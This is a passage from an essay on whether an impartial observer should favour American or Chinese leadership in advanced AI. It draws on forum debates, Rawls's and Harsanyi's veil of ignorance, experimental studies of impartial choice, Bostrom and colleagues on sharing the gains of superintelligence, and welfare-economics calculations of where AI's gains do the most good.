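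The weak point is that the correction mostly benefits voters. An American government that ruins its citizens' savings will probably lose the next election, but it may not lose any state for ruining Cuba's economy. Wright's list covers presidents of both parties. Free institutions therefore protect foreigners only if enough citizens care what happens to them, and this protection is strongest where citizens have foreign ties. As a commenter on *Beating China to ASI* observed, nearly a million people from every part of the world become American citizens each year, while China naturalises almost nobody. Voters who came from Nigeria or the Philippines protect people there better than a clause in the Constitution that doesn't mention them. That protection is still weak, and a government that restricts immigration weakens it further.

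### Evidence or patriotism in disguise

Many of the people who make the case for American leadership are American, so their preference may be disguised patriotism. Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither the United States nor China, questioned that preference in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumed that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked what his life would be like as a foreigner under the American government or the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It was not obvious to him that he should support either.

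Some of the answers, including Grunewald's points about openness, addressed his question directly. One commenter argued that almost every country has descendants living in America, and that the heads of Google and Microsoft were born in India. Others replied that the current American administration was unfriendly to foreigners. A few thought China would share AI's wealth more equally. Jackson Wagner, who leaned towards the United States, answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that elections would let Americans change course if AI upended their economy.

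Another participant thought that America's universal ideals might make it the more dangerous winner. A Chinese AI might hold that Confucian thought suits China and leave other countries to philosophies it considers worse, while an American AI might hold that democracy is right for everybody and try to remove the Taliban. Someone living under the Taliban might welcome that, but a power that wants to spread its ideals everywhere has more reason to rule the world. Whether foreigners would be worse off being ignored or interfered with depends a lot on their circumstances.

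In a similar exchange, *About the US vs. China argument*, an outsider asked for an unselfish reason to favour America. One person suggested that it was a functioning democracy. The reply was that people far from both countries' borders are more likely to be bombed by America than by China. The defender then said he had been guessing about a future with powerful AI, not claiming that American foreign policy was better for the world at present.

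In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, who is not American, asked whether his support for the United States was just selfish, since he had American friends and had spent more time there than in China. To find out, he compared an American-led future with a CCP-led one on roughly utilitarian grounds, and he still favoured an American lead. He gave China more credit than its critics usually do. He thought a party with an unassailable hold on power might need less repression, and that very capable AI might help a planned economy avoid past blunders. He tentatively expected people in a CCP-led future to have fairly good lives but to miss out on moral progress. He thought most of the recent widening of concern, to women, minorities, animals and future people, had begun in the West, and that a pluralist society was more likely to continue it. He also cited Taiwan,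 which shares much of China's culture but has democratic institutions, as a sign that the problem was the party and not Chinese values.

Ending up with one's original view doesn't show bias, but some of Delaney's evidence is weaker than he thought. Mozi and his followers argued for impartial concern for everyone in China in the fifth century BC, more than two thousand years before Godwin. One commenter with a family history of trouble with the CCP slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, partly because belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. Another cited survey results that pointed the other way, with about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsing the creation of endless, extreme punishment for people who deserved it, against 10 to 14% of Americans. The researchers had excluded nearly two thirds of their participants for careless answers and similar faults,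 and attitudes to hell are weak evidence of how a government would use AI. Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that either population is the obvious guardian of humanity's future.

A patriotic Chinese citizen could also argue for backing China. Its government lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty within one working lifetime, and a party that did that for its own people might do it for the world. A critic could reply that Taiwan and South Korea grew just as dramatically and then became democracies. But neither the Chinese patriot's case nor the usual American one is much evidence of how a government would treat foreigners, because both rest on how it has treated its own people.

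Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance. In the discussion of *China Derangement Syndrome*, a commenter from outside the US objected that he shouldn't be under surveillance either. Several Americans, some of them employees of AI companies, told him he should mind surveillance less when the United States did it. They assumed he already trusted the United States, but anyone arguing for American benevolence has to give people like him a reason to.

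### Whether benevolence survives power

A lead would go to whoever held power in the winning country at the time, and leaders change. *Beating China to ASI* (artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability) considers several futures in which AI obeys at least one person. If a single leader ends up in control, the writer thinks the main question is whether that person is a psychopath. He also thinks leaders differ more within each country than between countries. He expects most non-psychopaths with near-absolute power would mostly help people, because they would give up almost nothing by doing so.

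He also doubts that democracy would last. On one theory, Western elites extended the vote because they feared strikes and revolutions. AI could remove that fear, since AI workers are unlikely to strike and military drones are unlikely to side with rebels. His preference for an American victory is clear mainly in the scenario where AI leaves governments much as they are, which he considers the least likely.

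He is too optimistic about secure rulers. The reading of the evidence most favorable to the CCP, offered by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is that it represses ordinary people much less now than under Mao, partly because surveillance has made the party more secure. But Delaney himself noted that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their grip even when firmly in control. The doubts about American democracy are more persuasive. The checks that make the United States a trustworthy candidate work because a president needs other people's cooperation, and an AI that could overpower foreign armies could also replace many of those people. The case for backing an American lead therefore weakens as that lead grows, because a decisive strategic advantage might make courts, journalists and voters irrelevant, while a modest lead would leave them in place.

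For the same reason, some impartialists would rather back particular leaders or principles than countries. In *or block deployment when we actually really should deploy*, a commenter who strongly preferred certain Western AI executives to Xi Jinping still thought it harmful to express this as a hope that China wouldn't be first. In practice, though, material support such as chips and electricity goes to a government rather than a set of principles, and later governments inherit what it builds.

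### How rivals would respond

A rival would respond to another state's pursuit of dominance. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that China might react to an American bid for decisive advantage by hindering the American project, starting a similar one or, in an extreme case, attacking before the project was finished. The article also points out that America could finish a race ahead of China and still be worse off than if it had never started the race, because a race can harm both countries.

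A very large lead might reduce the danger of war, since a rival with no hope of winning has less reason to fight. Delaney found the effect unclear, because a desperate country might also fight sooner. The danger matters more to an impartialist than to a nationalist, since a war between nuclear powers would harm billions of people in countries outside the race.

A small increase in the risk of war can cancel the benefit of supporting the more benevolent power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a world led by the better power would be worth 80, a world led by the worse one 60, and a world ruined by war nothing. Without outside support, the chance of ruinous war is 5%, and the better power has a 70% chance of winning if such a war is avoided, for an expected value of 70.3. Support raises that 70% to 80%, but if it also raises the chance of war above 7.5%, the expected value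 falls. If the worse power's world were worth 75 instead of 60, support would do more harm than good once the chance of war rose above about 5.6%. The smaller the difference in benevolence between the powers, the less added risk of war is justified to help the better one win.

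## Thought experiment: choosing who controls AI without knowing your country

Most people who compare the United States with China as a possible world leader have a stake in the answer. Philosophers have a thought experiment for removing that kind of bias. The economist John Harsanyi used a version of it in the 1950s, and the philosopher John Rawls gave it its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know how societies work in general but not their own class, sex, race, talents or religion, so they can't tailor the rules to suit themselves. He called this situation the original position.

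In a global original position, the choosers don't know their nationality either. A chooser deciding who should control transformative AI knows only that of every 100 people in the world, about four are American, 17 are Chinese and 79 are neither. If she chooses American control, she has a 96% chance of living under the power of a government she can't vote out.

### Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's chooser

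Harsanyi's chooser is self-interested and assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone, so her expected wellbeing is the average wellbeing of the population. She therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average. When the size of the population is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total wellbeing, so her self-interested choice behind the veil is the same as a utilitarian's.

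Rawls started from similar conditions but reached a different conclusion, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) point out in *Choosing Justice*. He thought people behind the veil would play safe, because any of them might turn out to have the worst life. They would agree on a liberty principle, which gives everyone the most extensive basic liberties that all can have together. They would also accept inequalities of wealth and position only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities do the most for the least advantaged. He called this last condition the difference principle. Liberty has priority, so a rise in income can't make up for losing it. When the choice is between a few whole arrangements, playing safe means choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

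Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should stay in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash, however small the risk. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and an aversion to risk, which other reasonable people may not share.

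Rawls's answer was that maximin suits only unusual choices, in which people have no reliable odds, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and, if they gamble, risk outcomes they could hardly accept. Flying to Chicago is not such a choice, but handing AI to one state might be, depending on how well anyone can estimate the odds and how bad the worst outcome would be.

### Why Rawls stopped at the border

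In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls used the original position twice, but he did not extend it to individuals worldwide. Citizens first choose principles for their own society. Representatives of whole peoples, who don't know how large or strong their people is, then choose principles for relations between societies. Liberal peoples agree on these principles first. According to the *Critical Notice of John Rawls The Law of Peoples*, Rawls then argued that some well-ordered but non-liberal societies, which don't grant the full range of democratic rights, would accept the same principles.

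Rawls considered starting with a single choice by everyone in the world. Understanding Society's *Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011) quotes him as writing that there was "no clear initial answer" about which way to begin. He preferred to build on his work about domestic society, and noted that peoples organised by governments already exist almost everywhere. He also wanted liberal societies to tolerate decent non-liberal ones, which would be difficult if the rules treated every individual on Earth as a free and equal citizen.

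Rawls also imagined two peoples who begin equally rich, one of which industrialises while the other chooses a more leisurely life. Decades later the industrial people is twice as wealthy. A global difference principle would keep taxing it for the benefit of the other, and he found this unacceptable when both had chosen freely. He accepted only a duty to help a poor society until it could run just institutions of its own.

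Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought Rawls should have applied the veil to everyone at once. For Pogge, nationality is an accident of birth, like race, sex or class, and should be hidden for the same reasons. In Simon Drew's summary, Beitz replied that the example of the two peoples relied on a false analogy between peoples and individuals. A person may fairly bear the results of her own choices, but a child in the poorer country did not choose its economic policy. Rawls also argued that a society's political culture largely explains its poverty. Pogge answered that culture matters, but global economic institutions also help keep poor countries poor. In *Rawls on International Justice* (2001), Pogge asked why Rawls accommodated non-liberal societies abroad but not people with non-liberal views at home. In *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000), Beitz still saw Rawls's book as a powerful challenge.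 If Rawls's more modest premises led to similar policies, cosmopolitan criticism would lose much of its force.

For AI, the dispute matters more for how the gains are shared than for who has control. Rawls's argument could justify not requiring a country that invested in chip factories to share its income forever with one that didn't. But it can't justify exposing the other country to a dangerous technology, because a people that stays out of the race has not chosen its risks. His representatives also wouldn't agree to let one people dominate the rest, because they don't know whether theirs is the strong one. The principles Rawls expected them to choose include the independence and equality of peoples and a ban on intervention. A decisive strategic advantage would make all of these depend on one government's goodwill. Beitz and Pogge would also want the gains shared worldwide.

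A world state would not necessarily satisfy Rawls either. He agreed with Immanuel Kant that it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. So his version of the thought experiment gives more support to a treaty or a balance of power than to handing AI to a single world authority.

### A choice between one state's control and shared control

An example with invented payoffs shows where Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers disagree. The payoffs measure wellbeing, so they already reflect that an extra dollar helps a rich person less. Under American control, the 4% of people who are American get 100 each. Everyone else gets 40 if the United States turns out to be benevolent and 10 if it doesn't. Under shared control, everyone gets 35.

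If the United States is benevolent, the average is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 40, or 42.4. If it isn't, the average is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 10, or 13.6. When the chance of benevolence is *p*, the expected average is 13.6 + 28.8*p*. Harsanyi's chooser backs American control only if this exceeds the 35 expected from shared control, which requires *p* to be above about 74%. Rawls's chooser compares the worst outcomes, 10 under American control and 35 under shared control, and picks shared control unless benevolence is certain.

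Small changes in the payoffs move Harsanyi's threshold a long way.

| Change to the example | Chance of benevolence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Shared control gives everyone 40 | 92% |
| Shared control gives everyone 25 | 40% |
| A state that isn't benevolent leaves foreigners with 25 | 49% |
| A state that isn't benevolent leaves foreigners at −50, worse than not living | 91% |
| Shared control has a 20% chance of collapsing and leaving everyone with 5 | 53% |
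| Foreigners lose 8 under any foreign control, because they have no say | No chance is high enough |

The last entry matters most for the benevolent-power argument. A benevolent ruler could give foreigners medicine and income but decide everything important for them. If living like that makes a foreigner 8 units worse off, then even a perfectly benevolent American government produces an average of only 34.7, below the 35 from sharing. Someone who thinks having a say matters little will put the loss lower, and if it is below about 7.7 units, control by one state can again produce the higher average. This number could account for most of the disagreement between supporters of a benevolent hegemon and supporters of shared control. Rawls's priority for liberty has a similar effect, since it rules out trading a person's basic political liberties for a higher income.

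Maximin doesn't always favour shared control. If shared control has even a 1% chance of collapsing into a war that leaves everyone with 5, its worst outcome is worse than living under a harsh hegemon, so maximin favours the hegemon. If both arrangements carry some risk of killing everyone, maximin can't distinguish between them. Harsanyi raised the same objection on a smaller scale with his example of the flight to Chicago. Because maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, it gives unstable advice when every arrangement could end in disaster.

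The threshold for backing China is only about 39% if winning brings 100 to each of the 17% of people who are Chinese, even though nothing in the example makes China kinder than the United States. The threshold is lower because the example assumes that each winner gets the same amount however many winners there are. If China's larger population instead has to divide a fixed total prize, the threshold returns to 74%. Population is therefore a poor reason to prefer one country's dominance unless the total benefits grow with the number of citizens.

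Rawls's doubts about odds apply more strongly to the estimate of benevolence than to the population figures. Anyone can look up how many people are American, but no state has ever held a decisive advantage in AI, so there is no record of how often such a state treats foreigners well. Someone who estimates 80% may have little reason to choose that over 60%. In the original example, this uncertainty justifies caution even without maximin, because one state's control adds at most 7.4 to the average and may subtract 21.4, and the threshold falls within the range of guesses an honest person might make.

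### What people choose in experiments

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought philosophers had made little progress because each had tried to work out alone what an impartial group would decide. They put the question to real groups of students who had not studied theories of justice. The students discussed four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, raise the average, raise the average above a guaranteed floor, or raise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. Each student knew they would later draw an income class at random and receive money accordingly.

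According to *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler 2020), most groups chose to raise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and none chose Rawls's difference principle. Other researchers later replicated the result, including in Poland. In the AI example, a person with this view who sets the minimum at 20 would reject American control because it might leave foreigners with 10. If the United States could bind itself to leave nobody below 25, she would accept it at a 49% chance of benevolence. But nobody could enforce that promise against a state able to dominate everyone else.

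Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People in the veil group first considered a dilemma as if they might be any of those affected, then judged an ordinary version of it. Their answers were compared with those of people who had skipped the first step. In one case, reported by the careers site Ladders, a hospital is short of oxygen, and taking one patient off it would save nine others. The veil group more often favoured saving the larger number. After testing other explanations, the researchers concluded that the effect was not due to anchoring on a number, practice with probabilities or simply taking other people's perspectives.

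One of the experiments came close to testing national priority by asking participants which of two charities should receive a real $200 donation. As Karen Huang explained in Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), one charity would cure an American of blindness and the other would help people in India. People in the veil group first imagined that they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. They gave to the Indian charity more often than the comparison group did. The exercise therefore weakened a preference for compatriots, at least in a decision about $200 and other people's eyesight.

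The exercise can also reduce self-interest. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people in one study and 1,276 in another whether scarce ventilators should go to younger Covid-19 patients. Older participants normally opposed this, but after imagining that they didn't know their own age, they supported it.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Their design weakens that inference because it gives participants the odds, as Harsanyi would, whereas Rawls's choosers don't know them. Paulo and Pölzler suspect that people who don't know their odds might fear much worse ones and choose differently. The experiments show that people given equal odds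 often reason as Harsanyi predicted, but not that equal odds are the right way to represent impartiality.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose a principle for an AI. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant added to the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the worst-off players. Some participants knew which field they had and others didn't. The other three players were computer bots, although most participants believed they were people.

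In four of the studies, people behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off. In the largest study with a written version of the game, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high as for people who knew their position. If half of the informed group had chosen that principle, for example, about 72% of the group behind the veil would have chosen it. The odds were 2.2 times as high in a version where participants moved a figure around a screen, and 9.3 times as high in the first study, which had only 239 people and gave a very uncertain estimate. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no clear effect.

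The researchers then offered participants another round in a new position. Some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. In the first study, concern for fairness in people's own explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. That counts against the theory that Rawls's chooser helps the worst off only out of aversion to risk. But people wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons.

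Huang's participants favoured the greater number and Weidinger's favoured the worst off, but the results are compatible because the dilemmas differ. In the hospital, anyone who isn't helped dies, so saving nine people instead of one doesn't make the worst outcome any worse. In the harvesting game, collecting the most trees meant giving more help to players who already had the best fields. Control over AI could resemble either case. If a state used its lead to cure diseases in every country, that would be like the hospital. If it made its own rich population richer, that would be like helping the players with the best fields.

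Paulo and Pölzler see two uses for such experiments. Researchers can test a philosopher's claim that people behind a veil would choose a certain rule. They can also test whether the veil makes people more impartial, and whether it does so better than other methods. Paulo and Pölzler describe a comparison by Fernando Aguiar, Alice Becker and Luis Miller in which people who imagined themselves as outside observers reached more impartial judgments than people behind a veil. A majority in either experiment could still be wrong.

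None of these studies examined who should control AI. Weidinger and colleagues say that their results might change if one of the parties owned the AI system, which is the situation of the United States and China. Partialists can also reject the method. Beitz and Pogge have the veil hide nationality because they think it is morally irrelevant, but someone who believes that citizens have special duties to each other will say that the veil hides a reason they should act on. The method is therefore better at showing that someone who claims to be impartial favors their own country than at refuting someone who openly defends doing so.

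### Dividing the benefits and control of superintelligence

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) applies the veil of ignorance to the real world, where nobody is sure when or where superintelligence will arrive, or who will build it. Since most people care more about avoiding poverty than about becoming immensely rich, they would all gain from agreeing beforehand that the winners will share their gains. The agreement would work like insurance, so it requires no concern for strangers.

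They extend the argument to power, suggesting that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If so, a gamble on which country will rule is bad even for people who might win, and individuals should keep some guaranteed rights or power over their own circumstances.

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight that people with different views give to certain aims, rather than defending a single moral theory. They propose three criteria for allocating wealth and power.

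- Universal benefit: everyone alive during the transition gets some share of the gains, because everyone bears some of the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could die if it goes wrong.
- Epsilon-magnanimity: aims that few people oppose, such as a decent income for everyone, should be met once they cost only a tiny fraction of total resources. ("Epsilon" is the mathematician's name for a very small quantity.)
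- Continuity: wealth and power should not become needlessly concentrated or change hands at random, and institutions should stay stable enough for people to make and keep agreements.

By one calculation, 5% of the world's output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. A state that became rich enough could end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its income. In such a world, whether the leading state gives anything matters much more than whether it gives 1% or 10%.

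This lets a state be benevolent while giving up little, but a generous dictator could meet the same standard. Bostrom and colleagues mention that at least a little generosity could be secured either by having many actors shape the future or by having one very powerful actor that is reliably generous. Having many actors is safer if their characters vary independently. Suppose that each of five powers has a 70% chance of being willing to help foreigners and could afford to do so alone. The chance that none of them would help is about 0.2%, compared with 30% if a single power controlled everything. The advantage shrinks if the powers copy one another, or if competition uses up the money they would have given away.

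Another of their criteria points towards concentrated power. If AI makes it easy to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, someone must be able to prevent its use, perhaps through surveillance or a single world authority. They call this conditional stabilization, because it applies only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. The collapse of shared control in the example above poses the same danger. A joint body with the power to intervene would also meet this criterion if it could act quickly enough, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that negotiating and ratifying treaties may take too long.

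They also doubt whether people could meaningfully consent once very capable AI existed. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, people's agreement would be poor evidence that a deal was fair, unless they had a comparable AI to advise them. Foreigners' consent to one state's leadership would therefore mean more before that state had a large lead than afterwards.

The chance to agree on insurance may be passing. Bostrom and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in 2016, when it was much less clear who would build the most advanced AI. By late 2026, American companies are ahead, and most countries other than China have nothing comparable. The United States has less reason to insure itself than it had ten years ago, though another country could still take the lead. The 79% of people who belong to neither the United States nor China now need insurance more but have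 less bargaining power to get it.

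## Welfare economics: where AI's gains do the most good

Bostrom and colleagues noticed that a rich enough state could end poverty abroad with a tiny fraction of its income. Their arithmetic works because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's, a pattern called diminishing marginal utility. Economists have tried to measure how much less, and an impartialist can use their estimates to compare ways of dividing the gains from AI.

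### What an extra dollar is worth

The standard formula gives a person's wellbeing, *u*, from her yearly consumption, *c*, which for most poor people is close to their income:

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

The elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), is about the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar to someone falls when their consumption rises by 1%. If η were zero, a dollar would be worth the same to everybody. When η is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm instead, *u*(*c*) = ln *c*. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000.

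HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses this formula to judge public spending. Its *Discounting* (2026) sets the elasticity at 1.0 when comparing benefits now with benefits later, when people will probably be richer. It also cites higher estimates of 1.3 (Layard and colleagues, 2008) and 1.5 (Groom and Maddison, 2018). The Treasury used 1.3 when comparing rich and poor people living at the same time. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report the Treasury commissioned, put the plausible British range at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both comparisons. At 1.25, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. University of York (2026) reports that the Treasury has since cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the figure Freeman and Groom proposed.

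### A trillion dollars from AI

Suppose AI produces an extra trillion dollars in one year. The money could go to 340 million Americans living on $80,000 a year each, or to 800 million people living on $900 a year each. The second group is roughly the tenth of humanity below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

Each American would get about $2,940, raising their income by 3.7%. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, that adds ln(82,940 / 80,000), or 0.036 units per person and about 12 million units in all. Each of the poorest people would get $1,250, which more than doubles their income. That adds ln(2,150 / 900), or 0.87 units per person and about 700 million in all, which is 57 times as much wellbeing from the same money.

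The ratio depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Value of an extra dollar to someone on half the income | Total gain to the poorest, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 57 times |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times | 157 times |
| 1.3 | 2.5 times | 193 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 438 times |

With logarithmic wellbeing, the world's poorest would gain as much as the Americans even if only 1.1% of the trillion reached them, or about $14 each. If the whole trillion went to the 34 million poorest Americans, and they lived on $15,000 each, it would produce about 37 million units. That is three times the gain from an even split among Americans, but only a nineteenth of the gain from giving the whole trillion to the world's poorest.

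The calculations assume that two people with the same income are equally well off, wherever they live. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Prices also differ, so $900 buys more in a village in Malawi than in Ohio. But to reject the conclusion, an impartialist would have to believe that the formula overstates the value of money to the poor more than fiftyfold.

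Freeman and Groom's warning about "transformational projects" is harder to dismiss. They think projects large enough to affect the growth of the whole economy are too complex for a standard discount rate and need a full analysis of their effects on welfare. Transformative AI fits that description. An extra $1,250 would do less for people on $900 if wages and prices changed at the same time, for example because machines had taken over the work their countries export. The formula can show who would benefit most from a given gain in income, but it needs a separate forecast of incomes.

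The argument that gains are worth more to poorer people also applies to money but not to health. The Treasury discounts future health benefits at a lower rate than future income because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. By the same reasoning, a year of life is worth no more to a Nigerian than to an American. The case for sending new medicines to Nigeria is that they would save more years there. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country.

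### Giving priority to the worse off

Utilitarians care where the dollars go only because dollars produce more wellbeing in some places than in others, and they count every unit of wellbeing the same. Prioritarians also weight dollars by the wellbeing they produce, but they then give that wellbeing more weight the worse off the person who receives it.

If the second weight is inversely proportional to the square root of income, a unit of wellbeing counts twice as much for someone with a quarter of another person's income, and about 9.4 times as much for someone on $900 as for an American on $80,000. In the example, this raises the advantage of giving the trillion to the poorest from 57 times to 438 times. The increase is less than 9.4-fold because the recipients' priority falls as the money makes them less poor.

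The figure of 438 also appears in the table above, for a utilitarian who thinks the elasticity is 1.5. With logarithmic wellbeing, an extra dollar adds 1/*c* units, and the prioritarian multiplies that by 1/√*c*, which gives 1/*c*^1.5. The utilitarian with an elasticity of 1.5 gets the same expression without any priority weight. The two would therefore agree about every division of money, but for different reasons.

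Freeman and Groom call the number that the Treasury uses to compare rich and poor "inequality aversion", and it could include a moral preference for equality as well as how much money is worth to each group. A prioritarian who takes 1.3 for this number and then adds a priority weight might therefore count the same concern twice. An impartialist can avoid the problem by using logarithmic wellbeing, which is at the low end of the British range, and treating the resulting 57 as a cautious estimate.

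### What governments' conduct implies about foreigners

A government could keep the trillion dollars at home and still care about foreigners. Its choice would be consistent if it gave its own citizens' wellbeing more than 57 times the weight of the poorest foreigners'. Economists have tried to infer the weight the United States actually uses.

*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) models a single world income tax designed to maximise welfare without regard to borders. This tax would cut the Gini coefficient of world consumption from 0.69 to 0.25, where 0 means everyone consumes the same amount and 1 means one person consumes everything. When each country redistributed optimally, but only among its own people, world inequality hardly changed, because most of it lies between countries.

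Actual foreign aid was much smaller than the transfers under the world tax. Kopczuk and colleagues calculated that American policy gave the welfare of people in the poorest countries a weight as low as 1/2,000 of an American's. Low aid could reflect either little concern for foreigners or an expectation that little of the money will reach them, and the figure combines the two. If the United States expects a tenth of the money to arrive, the weight on foreigners is about 1/200. If it gave foreigners equal weight, it would have to believe that only one dollar in 2,000 did any good.

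This is a poor measure of what Americans believe. The calculation dates from 2002 and assumes that a government chooses its aid budget to fit a moral view, when budgets result from bargaining between departments, lobbies and members of Congress. It also leaves out what foreigners gain from trade and from American research.

Governments seldom weight gains by income, even among their own citizens. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* examined 907 benefit–cost analyses from the United States, Britain and the European Union between 2016 and 2020, and only five, all British, used distributional weights. A government that counts every dollar the same implicitly gives the wellbeing of someone on $900 about 1/89 of the weight it gives the wellbeing of someone on $80,000. An American agency could therefore treat a foreigner's dollar like a citizen's and still neglect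 the world's poor. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) argues that distributional weights put the welfare of all individuals on a level playing field.

### A claim to benefit from technology

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that people everywhere have a moral claim to some of AI's benefits, so sharing them would be more than generosity, which is how aid is usually seen. Their thesis covers any technology that would transform many parts of life and could create enormous value. They hold that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from such technology, not just to have the opportunity. A farmer with no electricity, for example, has a theoretical opportunity to use a free chatbot but gets no benefit from it. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

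In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument under surgical drapes and kept it secret for more than three generations. Other doctors had nothing similar until the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the design for free. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

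Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence, the accident of birth, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and the injustice of the world economy. The human rights argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. The arguments from beneficence and the accident of birth still apply after that, and they are the most directly relevant to national priority.

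The beneficence argument resembles Singer's. Its demanding version requires each of us to always do whatever has the best results, so a company that lets a few people capture the gains from AI does wrong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh know that many people reject this version as too demanding, or because it lets some people's rights be traded for other people's gains. They rely on the weaker principle that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if we can do it with little sacrifice.

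But AI's developers spend huge sums and years of work on it, so one could accept the weaker principle and deny that it applies to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge a sacrifice relative to the good it does, and that the possible gains from sharing AI are so vast that even large sacrifices are relatively minor. They acknowledge that other philosophers, such as Richard Miller, think the absolute size of the sacrifice always matters.

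This reply gives up some of what made the weaker principle attractive, because most people who accept it imagine a small sacrifice. In the trillion-dollar example, the loss to Americans is only 1.8% of the gain to the poorest, but each American would notice the missing $2,940. If a sacrifice counts as small whenever the benefit is large enough, the weaker principle comes close to the demanding one. The argument works best where sharing takes little from the giver. Volvo went on selling cars after it gave away its seat belt design, and a company that publishes a trained AI model still has the model. But running the model for a billion people is expensive, because every answer takes computing power that someone has to buy.

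A person's chances in life depend far more on where she was born than on anything she does. In a country where average output is below $1,000 a person, it is almost impossible to earn the average income of a rich country. Nobody chooses where they are born, and many people think it unfair that some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Unequal access to earlier technologies such as steam power and electricity did much to create the gap between countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who control the next such technology therefore have a responsibility to use it to narrow the gap.

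Critics can say that nobody has a duty to fix someone else's bad luck. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that duties of this kind arise only when we have wronged someone or share certain institutions with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer partly that fairness does matter in ordinary moral life, and partly that trade rules sheltering industries in rich countries contribute to the inequality. They also consider why a duty to reduce inequality should involve technology when rich countries could send money instead. They answer that rich countries aren't sending it, and that when others fail to act, the responsibility may pass to whoever can.

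An argument from fairness can count in favour of a policy that welfare economics would reject. A policy that made Americans poorer and helped nobody would reduce inequality, so a pure egalitarian has at least one reason to favour it. Utilitarians and prioritarians have none, because it raises nobody's wellbeing. Likewise, if a state slowed its own AI industry and this only destroyed gains that foreigners would never have received, neither utilitarians nor prioritarians could support the slowdown on distributive grounds.

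Sharing could also weaken the incentive to invent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors deserve a fair return, both as a matter of justice and to keep research going, and that people who contribute more may be owed more. But they reject an exclusive right to the benefits. Many arrangements fall between those of the Chamberlens and Volvo, including a patent that expires, a subsidised price for poor countries and a public fund that pays the inventor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open which would work for AI. They also accept that some knowledge is too dangerous to publish. In that case a company can keep the system to itself and share what it produces, such as a medicine.

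### The Windfall Clause and other ways of sharing

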